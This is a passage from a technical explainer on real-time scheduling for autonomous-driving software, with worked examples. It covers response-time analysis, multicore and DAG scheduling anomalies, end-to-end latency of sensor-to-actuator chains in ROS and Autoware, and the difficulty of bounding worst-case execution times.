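The sum runs over all higher-priority tasks j, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. During the response time R, ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ jobs of task j arrive, and each takes Cⱼ. R appears on both sides because a longer response leaves time for more interruptions. Engineers therefore put a guess for R into the right-hand side, then put each result back in until it stops changing.

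Control has the highest priority, so its response time is 2 ms. For camera processing, a first guess of 10 ms allows one control job and gives 12 ms. Two control jobs arrive within 12 ms, which gives 14 ms, and 14 ms allows no more. For planning, the steps are:

| Guess for R | Control jobs (2 ms each) | Camera jobs (10 ms each) | New value of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ms | 3 | 1 | 46 ms |
| 46 ms | 5 | 2 | 60 ms |
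| 60 ms | 6 | 2 | 62 ms |
| 62 ms | 7 | 2 | 64 ms |
| 64 ms | 7 | 2 | 64 ms |

All three tasks meet their deadlines, planning with 36 ms to spare.

Now suppose a new planner needs 50 ms. The guesses go 50, 80, 96, 100 and 110 ms, and the engineer can stop there because planning has passed its 100 ms deadline. The planner has only 1 ms of work left at 99 ms, when a fourth camera job arrives and takes the processor, so planning finishes at 114 ms. A 49 ms planner would finish at 99 ms, just as the camera job arrives, so one extra millisecond of work adds 15 ms to the response time. The 49 ms version meets its deadline at a utilisation of 99.3%, far above the 78% that the simple bound allows.

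Even EDF cannot meet every deadline when planning takes 50 ms, because the tasks then need 3,310 ms of processor time in every 3,300 ms, a utilisation of 1.003. After a simultaneous release, EDF finishes the first planning job exactly on time by delaying the fourth camera job. But the backlog grows, and some job must miss its deadline within 3.3 s. Under EDF, any of the three tasks could be late, depending on how their deadlines align. Under fixed priorities, only planning is late, and control and camera processing still respond within 2 ms and 14 ms. This difference is one reason to accept the lower guaranteed utilisation of fixed priorities.

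### Waiting for less urgent work

So far, a job has waited only for more urgent jobs. It may also have to wait for a less urgent one that cannot be interrupted, for instance because that job is partway through updating data they share. This is *blocking*. Audsley and colleagues add a term B for the longest such wait:

R = C + B + Σ ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ

With a suitable locking rule, a job waits for at most one uninterruptible stretch of lower-priority work, so the blocking time B is the length of the longest such stretch.

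If the planner has an 8 ms stretch like this, control's worst response time rises from 2 ms to 10 ms, exactly its deadline, and camera processing's rises from 14 ms to 24 ms. If no planning job could be interrupted at all, control might have to wait 30 ms. It would then miss its deadline even though the processor still has a fifth of its time free, so checking utilisation alone would not reveal the problem.

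Driving software contains a lot of uninterruptible work. *A Survey of Real-time Scheduling on Accelerator-based Heterogeneous Architecture* (Zou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that CPU cores generally support preemption, but a copy between CPU and accelerator memory usually has to finish once it starts. ROS 2, the robotics middleware that Autoware uses, runs software as callbacks, functions that start when data or a timer arrives. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) describes a ROS 2 scheduler that never interrupts a subtask but can switch to more urgent work between subtasks. Splitting a long job into shorter subtasks therefore shortens the time that urgent work is blocked. The paper uses an analysis designed for this policy because results for full preemption or for the standard ROS 2 scheduler would not apply.

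### Several cores

Tasks can be shared among several identical cores in two basic ways. *Partitioned* scheduling assigns each task permanently to one core. Engineers can then apply the single-core tests to each core, but they first have to find an assignment that fits. *Global* scheduling keeps all ready jobs in one queue and lets them move between cores. Scheduling several cores is difficult because, as Liu had pointed out by 1969, a job can use only one core at a time even when others are free.

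Neither approach is always better. Vardanega, in *Real-Time Systems*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example for each, both on two cores.

| Example | Tasks (execution time / period) | Total utilisation | What fails | What works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/10, 5/10, 8/12 | 1.67 | Global EDF | Two 5/10 tasks on one core, 8/12 on the other |
| 2 | 9/10, 9/10, 2/10 | 2.00 | Any fixed assignment | Moving the 2/10 task between cores |

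In the first example, the two short jobs have earlier deadlines and occupy both cores until time 5. The third job then needs 8 units but has only 7 before its deadline at 12. The two cores have 14 units left between them, but the job can't run on both at once. In the second example, neither core has enough spare capacity to run the small task alongside a 90% task. The small task fits only if the scheduler runs it for one unit on each core and schedules the larger tasks around it.

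Global scheduling can fail at far lower utilisation. Suppose an eight-core chip runs eight small tasks that each need 1 ms every 100 ms, and a ninth that needs 100 ms every 100.5 ms. If all nine tasks release jobs together, the small jobs run first under both EDF and rate-monotonic priorities because their deadlines and periods are shorter. The large job therefore starts 1 ms late. Under EDF it finishes at 101 ms, half a millisecond after its deadline. Under rate-monotonic priorities the next small jobs interrupt it at 100 ms, and it finishes at 102 ms. Both misses occur with the chip about 87% idle. Researchers call this the Dhall effect, after a 1978 paper by Dhall and Liu.

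According to Davis and Burns, the Dhall effect turned researchers away from global scheduling for about two decades, until work in 1997 showed that the problem came more from tasks with very high utilisation than from global scheduling itself. Florida State University's *Real Time Systems* notes say that the effect was used as an excuse for partitioning, and that the example depends on mixing extremely heavy tasks with extremely light ones. Driving computers have such mixtures, since control needs a few milliseconds and perception needs most of a core.

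Global scheduling also breaks an assumption of the exact test, that the worst case occurs when tasks are released simultaneously. On several cores, this is not always true, according to lecture slides from the Swedish university Chalmers. An engineer who reuses the single-core argument may therefore calculate a response time that is too short.

### Jobs with parallel parts

A large job can use several cores at once if programmers divide it into parts. Researchers draw such a job as a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Each node is a part that runs on one core, and an arrow from one part to another means that the second has to wait for the first. The graph's *volume* is the total execution time of all the parts. Its *length* is the execution time along the longest path of arrows, which adding cores can't shorten.

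In 1969 Ronald Graham, a mathematician, published a bound that uses only these two numbers. On m identical cores,

R ≤ length + (volume − length)/m

The bound holds for any scheduler that never leaves a core idle while a part is ready to run. *Bounding the Response Time of DAG Tasks Using Long Paths* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2022) explains why. Tracing back from the last part to finish, each time to the predecessor that finished last, gives a path through the task. Whenever no part on this path is running, the next one must be waiting for a core, so all m cores are busy with other work. If the path is the longest one, that other work is at most volume − length, which m cores complete in (volume − length)/m. Adding the path's own length gives the total response time, which is lower for a shorter path.

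Their example has six parts:

| Part | Execution time | Waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | – |
| A | 3 | Start |
| B | 1 | Start |
| C | 3 | Start |
| D | 1 | A and B |
| End | 1 | C and D |

The volume is 10, and the longest path (Start, A, D, End) has a length of 6. On two cores the bound is 6 + (10 − 6)/2 = 8, but the job never takes more than 7. To take 8, the four units of work outside the longest path, in B and C, would have to divide evenly between the cores and delay the path by 2. C is a single three-unit part that can't be split, so most of it has to run alongside the path.

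Such pessimism means using more hardware than necessary. A common approach, federated scheduling, gives each graph its own cores and uses Graham's bound to decide how many. In this example, the bound requires four cores to guarantee a deadline of 7, although two are enough. He et al. tighten the bound by subtracting several long paths from the total work instead of one. With two cores and C counted as a second path, one unit of other work is left for one core to run, so the bound is 6 + 1 = 7. *Multi-Path Bound for DAG Tasks* (2023) develops the idea further but keeps Graham's assumptions, including identical cores, which does not hold for a driving chip that mixes CPU cores with a GPU.

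### When faster is later

On one core, with full preemption and independent tasks, a job that finishes early never delays the others. It can delay them when jobs run to completion on several cores. Graham (1966) showed in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* that adding processors, shortening jobs or removing the need for one job to wait for another can each make the whole set finish later.

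Harvey Mudd College's *Scheduling Anomalies* slides use an example with nine jobs. Job 1 takes 3 units of time, jobs 2, 3 and 4 take 2 each, jobs 5 to 8 take 4 each, and job 9 takes 9. Jobs 5 to 8 can start only after job 4 finishes, and job 9 only after job 1 finishes. Whenever a core is free, it runs the lowest-numbered ready job to completion. The slides give all the finishing times below except the one for shorter jobs, which follows from the same rule.

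| Change | Job 9 starts at | Everything finishes at |
|---|---|---|
| None (three cores) | 3 | 12 |
| A fourth core | 6 | 15 |
| Every job one unit shorter | 5 | 13 |
| Jobs 5 and 6 no longer wait for job 4 | 7 | 16 |

The finish time depends on when the long job 9 starts. In the original schedule, job 1 finishes while jobs 5 to 8 are still waiting for job 4, so job 9 starts at once. If every job is one unit shorter, jobs 1 and 4 finish at the same time. Jobs 5, 6 and 7 then take all three cores, and job 9 has to wait for them to finish.

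Simulating a schedule can understate its worst-case response time. An engineer who runs the schedule once with every job at its worst-case execution time gets 12, but a real run in which every job is shorter takes 13. Graham proved that on n processors, shortening jobs can lengthen a schedule by a factor of at most 2 − 1/n, which for three processors allows a finish as late as 20. His 1969 bound remains safe when jobs run short, and gives 19.3 for the original nine jobs on three cores.

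On mixed hardware, finishing some parts of a job faster can also make the whole job take longer. *A Timing-Anomaly Free Dynamic Scheduling on Heterogeneous Systems* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a seven-part graph on two types of CPU and two types of GPU. The response time was 18 when every part took its worst-case time, but 20.5 when some parts ran faster. A more cautious simulation, which treated every CPU and GPU as the slowest of its kind, gave 20, which was still too low.

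They restrict which processor each part may use, and in what order, while the system is running. They prove that under these restrictions a part that finishes early can never delay the whole, so a single simulation gives a safe bound. The proof covers only work that runs without preemption. On randomly generated graphs, the worst-case response time fell by 5% to 25% on average, while the average response time rose by 4.2%, which is a reasonable trade for a hard deadline.

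### Assumptions that driving software breaks

Liu and Layland called two of their assumptions the least defensible: that all tasks are periodic, and that run times are constant. Engineers can work around both by assuming the shortest interval between jobs and the longest run time, but this leaves much of the processor unused. Yano and Azumi compare the classical models with the driving software Autoware and find further mismatches, including in what the deadline applies to, which resources the model covers and how much execution times vary.

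Driving tasks depend on one another because each stage needs the output of the one before. The scheduler handles individual callbacks, but the safety requirement applies to a whole chain of them. The graph model covers some of these dependencies, but it assumes that a part delivers its results when it finishes. Yano and Azumi point out that a ROS 2 callback can send a message at any point while it is running. The next callback may then start before the first has ended, which the graph model does not allow.

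The single-core test can also underestimate response times when tasks wait for messages. In an example from Audsley and colleagues, a high-priority task needs 3 units every 12, but may wait up to 4 units for a message before it can start. A lower-priority task needs 6 units and has a deadline of 10. The ordinary calculation gives the lower-priority task a response time of 9. But if one message is 4 units late and the next is on time, two high-priority jobs start only 8 units apart and both interrupt the same lower-priority job, which then takes 12 units and misses its deadline. To account for this, Audsley and colleagues replace ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ with ⌈(R + Jⱼ)/Tⱼ⌉, where Jⱼ is the longest delay before a job of task j can start. This correction requires a known upper bound on that delay.

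The analysis also takes each execution-time bound as given, but such bounds are hard to find for perception software. When one task exceeds its bound, a different task may miss its deadline. In the running example, suppose a crowded street makes three camera jobs in a row take 17 ms instead of 10. Camera processing still responds within 23 ms, inside its 33 ms deadline, but planning misses its deadline even though it stays within its own bound. At 16 ms per camera job, every task would still have met its deadline. Engineers can use the recurrence to find how large an error in each bound the system can tolerate.

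The classical tests cover only the CPU. Zou and colleagues report that when a job hands work to a GPU and waits, researchers often model it as suspending itself, which means it leaves the CPU and comes back later. Self-suspension is notoriously easy to analyse incorrectly. *Comments Paper* (2026), published in October, disproves a condition that other researchers had published for such tasks under EDF. Its counterexample has two tasks, one of which, in every 4 units of time, computes for 1 and suspends itself for 3. The published condition implies that some job must miss its deadline, but the other task can run during the suspensions, and both tasks always meet their deadlines. This mistake would only waste capacity, but a mistake in the opposite direction would approve a system that misses deadlines.

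Even a correct analysis for graphs is hard to apply in a vehicle. Yano and Azumi say that no existing system software handles a graph with a deadline as a single unit; programmers have to build one from threads and callbacks, which carry no information about the graph or its deadline. As a result, researchers have tested most published graph schedulers by analysis or simulation rather than on a running driving system.

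## Latency from sensor to actuator across several tasks

Schedulability tests show that each task finishes in time, but braking for an obstacle takes several tasks in sequence. Researchers call such a sequence, from sensor reading to actuator command, a *cause-effect chain*. In the running example, camera processing, planning and control each run on their own timer. Each job reads the latest stored result when it starts, without waiting for the previous task to produce a new one.

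A chain needs different measures from a single task:

| Measure | Starts at | Ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | A job's release | The same job's completion |
| Reaction time | An event in the world | The first actuator command that reflects it |
| Data age | The moment a sensor takes a reading | The moment a command based on it takes effect |
| Time disparity | The oldest of the readings being combined | The newest of them |

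Response time is the only one that a schedulability test covers.

### A late reaction with every deadline met

Suppose a stationary lorry comes into view 118 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s. If the vehicle has the same brakes, network and mechanical delay as PerceptIn's shuttle, its computer has 163 ms to issue a braking command. The three tasks have deadlines of 33, 100 and 10 ms, which add up to 143 ms, so the vehicle appears safe.

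The table below shows part of the schedule if the three tasks first start together and every job takes its worst-case execution time. Times are measured from the last image before the lorry appears.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | Camera processing reads an image, and the lorry comes into view just afterwards |
| 30 ms | A planning job starts, using the result from that image |
| 31, 64 and 97 ms | Camera processing reads three images that show the lorry, but newer results overwrite all three before planning reads them |
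| 130 ms | Camera processing reads a fourth image of the lorry |
| 142 ms | The next planning job starts, using the fourth image |
| 192 ms | The new plan is ready |
| 198 ms | A control job starts and reads the plan |
| 200 ms | Control issues the first command that reflects the lorry |

The reaction takes 200 ms, and the vehicle needs 1.1 m more room than it has, even though every job met its deadline. Both planning jobs finished 64 ms after their release, within their 100 ms deadline.

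### Adding up periods and response times

To guarantee a reaction time, engineers need an upper bound for the whole chain. Günzel, Teper and colleagues (2024), in *End-To-End Latency of Cause-Effect Chains*, a tutorial on the subject, trace the simplest one to a 2007 paper by Davare and colleagues. For a chain of n tasks with periods T and worst-case response times R,

reaction time ≤ (T₁ + R₁) + (T₂ + R₂) + … + (Tₙ + Rₙ)

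In the worst case, new data arrives just after a job has read its input. The data then waits up to one period for the task's next job to be released, and the next job takes up to R to finish. The same can happen at every task in the chain.

| Task | Period | Response time | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera processing | 33 ms | 14 ms | 47 ms |
| Planning | 100 ms | 64 ms | 164 ms |
| Control | 10 ms | 2 ms | 12 ms |
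| Whole chain | 143 ms | 80 ms | 223 ms |

The 223 ms bound consists of 42 ms of execution, 38 ms in which jobs wait for the processor, and 143 ms in which data waits for the next job to be released. Adding up the response times alone would give 80 ms, little more than a third of the bound.

Faster code therefore reduces the bound only modestly. If the planner needed 15 ms instead of 30, its response time would fall from 64 to 33 ms and the bound from 223 to 192 ms.

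### What tighter analyses recover

The sum is safe but pessimistic, because the worst case at one task can rule out the worst case at the next. Günzel and colleagues give a tighter bound that Dürr and colleagues published in 2019. It applies when two neighbouring tasks share a processor and the later one has lower priority, as planning does after camera processing. A planning job cannot start while a camera job is unfinished, so if both are waiting, planning runs second and gets the camera job's result. A planning job can miss that result only if it started before the camera job's release. The wait for the next planning job therefore begins at that release and overlaps with the camera job's response time. Subtracting this overlap, here 14 ms, lowers the bound to 209 ms.

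Control has higher priority than planning, so there is no such saving at that step.

For periodic tasks, engineers can also trace which job reads which result. The pattern of releases in the example repeats every 3.3 s. If all tasks are first released together and every job takes its worst-case time, the longest reaction time in that pattern is 200 ms, as shown in the table above.

However, tracing a single schedule is not a proof, because jobs often finish early. Suppose another lorry comes into view just after the image at 97 ms. In the schedule above, a control job runs from 128 to 130 ms, and camera processing then reads an image of the lorry before planning starts. The braking command follows at 200 ms, a reaction time of 103 ms. If that control job takes 1 ms instead of 2, planning starts at 129 ms, one millisecond before the new image. It uses the old image, so the lorry is not taken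 into account until the next plan. The braking command then comes at 300 ms, a reaction time of 203 ms, which exceeds the 200 ms maximum.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency*, show the same effect in an example where a chain's maximum reaction time rises from 8 to 12 time units because an unrelated task finishes early. To prevent this, they simulate the schedule once with worst-case execution times and record which job reads from which. At run time, the system enforces these pairings by delaying each reading job until the intended result is ready and keeping several past results so that a newer one cannot replace the one the job needs.

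Early finishes then provably cannot lengthen the reaction, so a single simulation gives the true maximum. In experiments on a single core, the maximum reaction time fell by 9% to 12% on average. Average latency was 11% to 41% lower than with an earlier remedy that makes every job last its full worst-case time.

Other analyses calculate a window in which each job may read its input and a window in which its output may be visible. They connect two jobs if the output window of one overlaps the input window of the other, and then find the longest path. *Schedulable Job-Level Dependencies for Cause-Effect Chains via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the bounds it uses are sound only if execution times are fixed or the system holds back the output of jobs that finish early. Driving software meets neither condition by default.

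Engineers can also reduce the chain's latency by choosing when each task is first released. *Optimal Task Phasing for End-To-End Latency* (Günzel and Becker, 2025) studies this for tasks whose periods are mostly multiples of one another. In the running example, the choice of first release times cannot prevent the worst alignment, because three camera periods take 99 ms. The camera therefore shifts by 1 ms relative to the planner in every planning period and eventually reaches every alignment. If the camera period were exactly 33⅓ ms, the alignment would never change. With all tasks released together, each plan would then use an image from the start of its own period, and the longest reaction would fall from 200 ms to 170 ms.

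### Why the longest reaction equals the oldest data

Reaction time is measured forward from an event to the system's response, while data age is measured back from a command to the sensor data it was based on. Researchers long analysed the two separately. In *On the Equivalence of Maximum Reaction Time and Maximum Data Age*, Günzel, Teper and colleagues (2023) proved that their maximum values are equal once data has first passed through the whole chain of tasks.

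In the lorry example, the lorry appears just after the image at 0 ms is taken, so the image does not show it. The vehicle keeps acting on that image until a command based on a newer one takes over at 200 ms. The age of the old image at that point and the time taken to react to the lorry are therefore both 200 ms.

The equality depends on how engineers measure data age. Günzel and colleagues measure it until a command based on newer data replaces the old one, because the brakes keep following the old command until then. Many papers measure it only until the control task issues its last command based on the old image. In the example that happens at 190 ms, so a requirement that data be no more than 195 ms old would be met under this definition but missed under Günzel and colleagues' definition.

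In their proof, Günzel and colleagues pick any task in the chain and two successive jobs of that task. They trace the earlier job's data back to the sensor and the later job's result forward to the actuator, then measure the time between the two ends. The longest such time is the maximum reaction time if the chosen task is first in the chain, and the maximum data age if it is last. They show that the maximum is the same whichever task is chosen, so the two are equal.

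The result needs very few assumptions about scheduling, and it holds across several processors or computers. In 10,000 randomly generated chains with typical automotive periods, the two values agreed every time. They also agreed in a simulated ROS 2 navigation system, where both were 4.0 s, partly because the ROS 2 executor adds delays. The proof also lets an analysis use the task with the longest period, which has the fewest jobs to trace, and this made the calculation up to 1,600 times faster.

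### Combining camera and lidar readings

Driving software has processing chains that merge. To locate a vehicle, perception may combine a camera image with a lidar scan taken at a different moment, and anything that moved in between appears in two places. The position error is the time disparity multiplied by the object's speed relative to the sensors. With a disparity of 50 ms, a lorry with a closing speed of 30 m/s shifts by 1.5 m and an oncoming car with a closing speed of 60 m/s by 3 m, but a pedestrian crossing at 1.5 m/s shifts sideways by only 7.5 cm. Software can correct for the vehicle's own motion if it knows that motion accurately, but correcting for another road user's motion requires an estimate of their speed.

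ROS offers a policy called ExactTime, which combines only messages with identical timestamps, but different sensors rarely produce those. Developers normally use ApproximateTime instead. Li, Jiang and colleagues, in *Worst-Case Latency Analysis of Message Synchronization in ROS* (2023), describe how it works:

1. Each sensor's messages wait in a separate queue. Once every queue has a message, the policy compares the oldest message in each and takes the newest of these as the *pivot*.
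2. It looks for the set, with the pivot and one message from every other queue, that has the smallest time disparity. It also considers the next message expected from each sensor.
3. If the best set includes a message that has not arrived, the policy waits. Otherwise it passes the set on and discards those messages and all older ones.

For N sensors, the disparity is at most

Δ = the largest value, for n from 2 to N, of (the sum of the n − 1 longest periods)/n

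where each period is the longest gap between two readings from that sensor. With two sensors, Δ is half the longer period. A 33 ms camera and a 100 ms lidar therefore have a bound of 50 ms, and adding a second 100 ms lidar raises it to 67 ms. The bound has to allow for irregular sensors. If the camera and a single lidar both keep perfect time, every scan has an image within 16.5 ms of it, which reduces the shift for the lorry from 1.5 m to 0.5 m.

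In *Worst-Case Time Disparity Analysis of Message Synchronization in ROS*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2022) checked that this description matches the real software. They ran their own version alongside the ROS 2 code in 700 settings, for half an hour each, and both produced identical sets. ROS also had a much lower worst-case disparity than CyberRT, the middleware of Baidu's Apollo driving system, in both the measurements and the proven bounds.

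But waiting for a better match delays the actuator's response. In an example from Li and colleagues, one sensor takes a reading every 6 time units and another every 20. An event happens just after both have taken a reading at time 0. The faster sensor captures it at time 6, but under the policy the software waits for the slower sensor and combines readings taken at 18 and 20. The actuator responds at 28. If the software had immediately combined the first new reading with the slower sensor's old one, the actuator would have responded at 11, but the readings would have been 6 units apart instead of 2.

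Li and colleagues also bound how long a message can wait. If D is the delay between a reading and its arrival at the synchroniser, the wait is at most

Δ + (the largest T + D of any sensor) − (the message's own shortest D)

If camera results arrive 10 to 14 ms after the image and lidar results arrive 20 to 40 ms after the scan, a camera result waits at most 50 + 140 − 10 = 180 ms. A second analysis lowers this bound to 130 ms by leaving out messages that the policy would never wait for. With perfectly regular sensors, the wait would be at most about 47 ms, so much of the bound covers irregular timing. An engineer who cannot rule out such irregularity has to add the full 130 ms to the chain's latency.

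*SEAM*, a synchroniser proposed in 2023, passes on the earliest messages that fall within a chosen time range instead of looking for the best match. This suits a safety requirement better, because the fusion software only needs the time disparity between messages to be tolerable, and reducing it further lengthens reaction time.

### Dividing the limit among tasks

Different teams often build different parts of a chain, and each needs a deadline it can check separately. Günzel and colleagues give a rule that allows this. If engineers cut a chain into parts, the maximum reaction time of the whole chain is at most the sum of the parts' maximum reaction times, even if the parts run on different computers with different schedulers.

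In the running example, each task's local deadline equals its period. If the teams guarantee only these deadlines, the chain's latency bound is 2 × 143 = 286 ms, although the actual response times would give a bound of 223 ms.

Suppose safety requires a reaction within 200 ms. The periods take up 143 ms, leaving 57 ms for the three local deadlines. Planning alone has a response time of 64 ms, so no division of the limit works. The engineers could shorten planning's period to 77 ms. Its response time would stay at 64 ms, and the total would become 47 + 141 + 12 = 200 ms. Planning would then use 39% of the processor instead of 30%, and any increase in a task's response time would push the total over the limit.

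Adding up worst cases can also lead engineers to reject a design that works. The original schedule, with its fixed release times, has a longest reaction time of 200 ms if every job takes its full execution time. It fails the requirement only because jobs may finish early, and Zhu and colleagues' method would fix that without running the planner more often.

### Autoware's local deadlines

Autoware is harder to divide because it mixes timers with software that starts when messages arrive. In the configuration that Yano and Azumi describe, data can wait up to 100 ms for the perception timer and 30 ms for the control timer, so the two timers can add up to 130 ms to the reaction time.

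Localisation can meet its 20 ms deadline while relying on data more than 20 ms old. Yano and Azumi (2024), in *Work-in-Progress*, explain that the program matching lidar scans to the map delivers a position only about every 100 ms. A second program fills the gaps by publishing an estimate every 20 ms. Planning therefore always has a recent estimate, but the latest scan behind it may be much older.

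They give three reasons why existing chain analyses do not fit Autoware:

- Some callbacks start only after the software has matched messages from several sources, while the analyses assume one source per input.
- Callbacks do not always take the oldest message in a queue. Some take every message, and others choose by timestamp.
- Data flows in loops. For example, the scan matcher uses the previous position estimate as its starting point.

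Their *multi-deadline model* avoids these problems by cutting the graph wherever data passes through a queue without starting the next callback. Each piece is a smaller graph with its own period and one starting callback. It has one or more final callbacks, each with its own deadline.

Yano and Azumi adapt global EDF to schedule the callbacks. Their scheduler ranks a final callback by its own deadline, and an earlier callback by the earliest deadline among the final callbacks that depend on it. For example, if a callback feeds two final callbacks due at 40 ms and 90 ms, the scheduler treats it as due at 40 ms.

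Simulations compared the adapted EDF with rate-monotonic scheduling and with a scheduler that simply keeps all cores busy. They used Autoware's periods and dependencies, with execution times drawn from measurements. Each scheduler was simulated 5,000 times, for 3 s per run on seven identical cores. At every level of load, the adapted EDF completed at least as many runs without a missed deadline as either of the others, and overall it did better than both.

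The experiment supports the scheduler but does not establish a safe reaction time. Yano and Azumi assume, based on practical experience, that the vehicle is safe if every piece meets its deadline. They leave open how to choose the deadlines and how meeting them affects reaction time and data age. In the experiment, they derived the deadlines from the longest path through each piece rather than from a braking distance. Each simulation also kept execution times constant, so it could not show delays caused by jobs finishing early, and it did not model a GPU.

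### Analysing the whole graph

*Real-Time Scheduling of Autonomous Driving System with Guaranteed Timing Correctness* (Sun, Duan and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps the graph whole and analyses all its rates together. Yano and Azumi cite it as an example of graph-level schedulability analysis.

*Priority Optimization for Autonomous Driving Systems to Meet End-to-End Latency Constraints* (2024) also models the driving system as a graph whose tasks run at different rates. It derives a new bound on the reaction time of the most important chains, then assigns priorities to minimize that bound, with a proof that the result is only slightly above the minimum. The new bound was on average 5.46% lower than existing ones, which would be about 12 ms on a bound of 223 ms. The priority assignment made more difference, raising the success rate in meeting all timing requirements by 19.24% over the baseline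 method.

A vehicle can react quickly and still use badly matched sensor data, so it needs limits on both reaction time and the mismatch, called disparity. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) handle both limits together in graphs that mix timers with tasks started by messages. Yano and Azumi write that researchers have analysed only a few such pairs of measures jointly. They suggest a timing contract that would limit data age and disparity and minimise end-to-end latency within those limits, but nobody has yet produced an analysis that covers all the measures.

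## How long a task can take

Scheduling tests and chain bounds both take each task's execution-time bound as given, so their guarantees depend on that bound being correct. In the running example, camera processing has a bound of 10 ms. If three camera jobs in a row each take 17 ms instead, planning can miss its deadline.

Engineers can mean four different things by such a number. The table uses invented values for the camera task.

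| | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Longest measured time | 8.3 ms | The slowest run in the tests |
| Measured maximum plus a margin | 10 ms | That run plus 20% |
| True worst case | 12 ms | Unknown for all but very simple programs |
| Proven upper bound | 25 ms | Analysis of the program and the processor |

A task's true worst-case time lies between its longest measured time and its proven bound. Adding a margin to the longest measured time can give a value above or below the true worst case, and here the result is 2 ms too low. A 20% margin is common, mostly because it has worked before. The proven bound is safe, but using its 25 ms for camera processing would make the three tasks appear to need 126% of the core, and engineers would reject a design that meets every deadline at the true 12 ms.

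### Proving a bound from the program

Static analysis calculates a bound without running the program. A typical tool works in four steps:

1. It splits the program into stretches of code with no branches, and maps the branches and loops that connect them.
2. It finds the largest number of times each loop can repeat, or asks the programmer for it.
3. It uses a model of the processor to find the longest time each stretch can take. Where it can't show that data will be in the cache, it assumes a slow trip to main memory.
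4. It finds the path through the program with the largest total.

Suppose a tracking program needs 0.5 ms to start and then handles up to 50 objects, each taking 0.10 ms if familiar and 0.18 ms if new. The program takes longest when all 50 objects are new, so the upper bound on its running time is 0.5 + 50 × 0.18 = 9.5 ms. Tests with at most 30 objects would never show a time above 5.9 ms. If the programmer sets no limit on the number of objects, the running time has no upper bound.

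Balszun, Geier and Chakraborty wrote in *Predictable Vision for Autonomous Systems* (2020) that carmakers routinely use commercial static timing analysis tools for conventional control software. They said no such analysis existed for GPUs or for FPGAs (chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure), and they expected this to continue. They added that carmakers are too sensitive to cost to accept very pessimistic bounds on execution time.

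The processor model is the main obstacle. An ordinary convolutional network performs the same operations on every image of a given size, so its longest path is easy to find. It is much harder to determine how long the hardware takes, partly because manufacturers don't publish enough detail. For *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems* (2026), Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues had to use timing experiments to work out which memory addresses share a circuit on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin AGX, a developer computer. They also had to estimate its memory timing because they found no public figures. On a large multicore chip, the model must also account for whatever the other cores and accelerators might be doing, and assuming the worst case for all of them at once produces a bound too long to use.

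### Busy scenes take longer

PerceptIn's shuttles needed 164 ms of computing on average but 740 ms in the slowest run. Gaps like this come partly from the scene in front of the vehicle and partly from the state of the hardware. Yano and Azumi argue that engineers should model the two separately.

In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) measured how the scene affects processing time in two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, using a workstation with an NVIDIA RTX 3090 GPU. They ran Apollo on recorded city drives and Autoware on simulated traffic. Both systems took longer to detect obstacles in a lidar scan when there were more obstacles. Apollo averaged about 118 ms per scan over the whole dataset, but they estimated it would need 95 ms with fewer than five detections. For Autoware the figures were 128 ms and 103 ms. In a sample of the recordings, Apollo dropped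 52.7% of the scans, which arrived 20 times a second.

Crowded scenes were rare in this data. Apollo detected more than 50 obstacles in under 0.3% of nearly 300,000 scans, and Autoware detected more than 20 in under 0.2% of 36,000. An engineer who treated the longest time measured on such data as the worst case would be relying on very few hard scenes. Pham and colleagues therefore built a tool that makes existing scans harder to process by adding obstacles, moving them closer together or scattering noise beside them. This raised average detection time by up to 11.5 ms and the share of dropped frames by 9%. The trend is more useful than the exact times because the tests ran on a workstation, not a vehicle computer.

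*Prophet*, by Liu, Dong and colleagues, had already traced much of this variation to the steps that process a variable number of proposals, such as image regions that may contain an object. A two-stage detector first finds these regions and then examines each one, so a busy street creates more work, whereas a one-stage detector always examines the same number of candidates. Some lane detectors also have a variable final step, in which they group the pixels that might belong to a lane. For one object detector and two lane detectors, the correlation between the number of proposals and the time for the later steps was between 0.90 and 0.96.

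A wider comparison in 2024 had similar results. In *CPT*, Liu, Wang and Shi ran eight networks for each of three perception tasks on more than 4,800 driving images. Object detectors were the fastest on average, but their running times varied most, especially those of two-stage detectors.

The amount of lidar data also varies. According to the survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), the number of laser points, and of occupied cells in the grid that many detectors use, rises and falls with traffic and weather. Engineers can also increase the load by merging several scans into a denser one, which *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) reports added 19 ms to a detector's 80 ms. The denser scan improved accuracy when delay was ignored, but the extra delay outweighed that gain.

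### The same work can take longer on busy hardware

A job can also take longer when the scene has not changed at all, because other programs are using the same memory. *PairSight* (2026), which studies neural networks sharing a GPU, approximates the time for one operation as

T ≈ T_compute + N_miss × (L_base + Q_shared)

T_compute is the time for the calculation itself. N_miss is the number of accesses that go to the shared cache and main memory, L_base is how long each access takes when nothing else is using the cache or memory, and Q_shared is the extra wait that other programs cause.

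The same arithmetic applies to a CPU task that waits for each memory access. Suppose the camera task calculates for 6 ms and makes 40,000 accesses of 100 ns each, which gives the 10 ms used earlier. If other programs, possibly including a passenger's video, add 150 ns to every access, the camera task takes 16 ms, the longest it can take while every task in the example still meets its deadline. If they add 175 ns, it takes 17 ms, and planning can miss its deadline.

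Sullivan and colleagues measured how large the extra wait can get. Main memory consists of banks that work in parallel, but each can have only one row of data open at a time, and switching rows takes about 60 ns. If every request needs a different row in the same bank, the memory delivers 64 bytes every 60 ns, or about 1.07 GB/s. On the Jetson Orin AGX, which has a peak memory bandwidth of 204.8 GB/s, they measured 1.04 GB/s in this worst case, about 0.5% of the peak.

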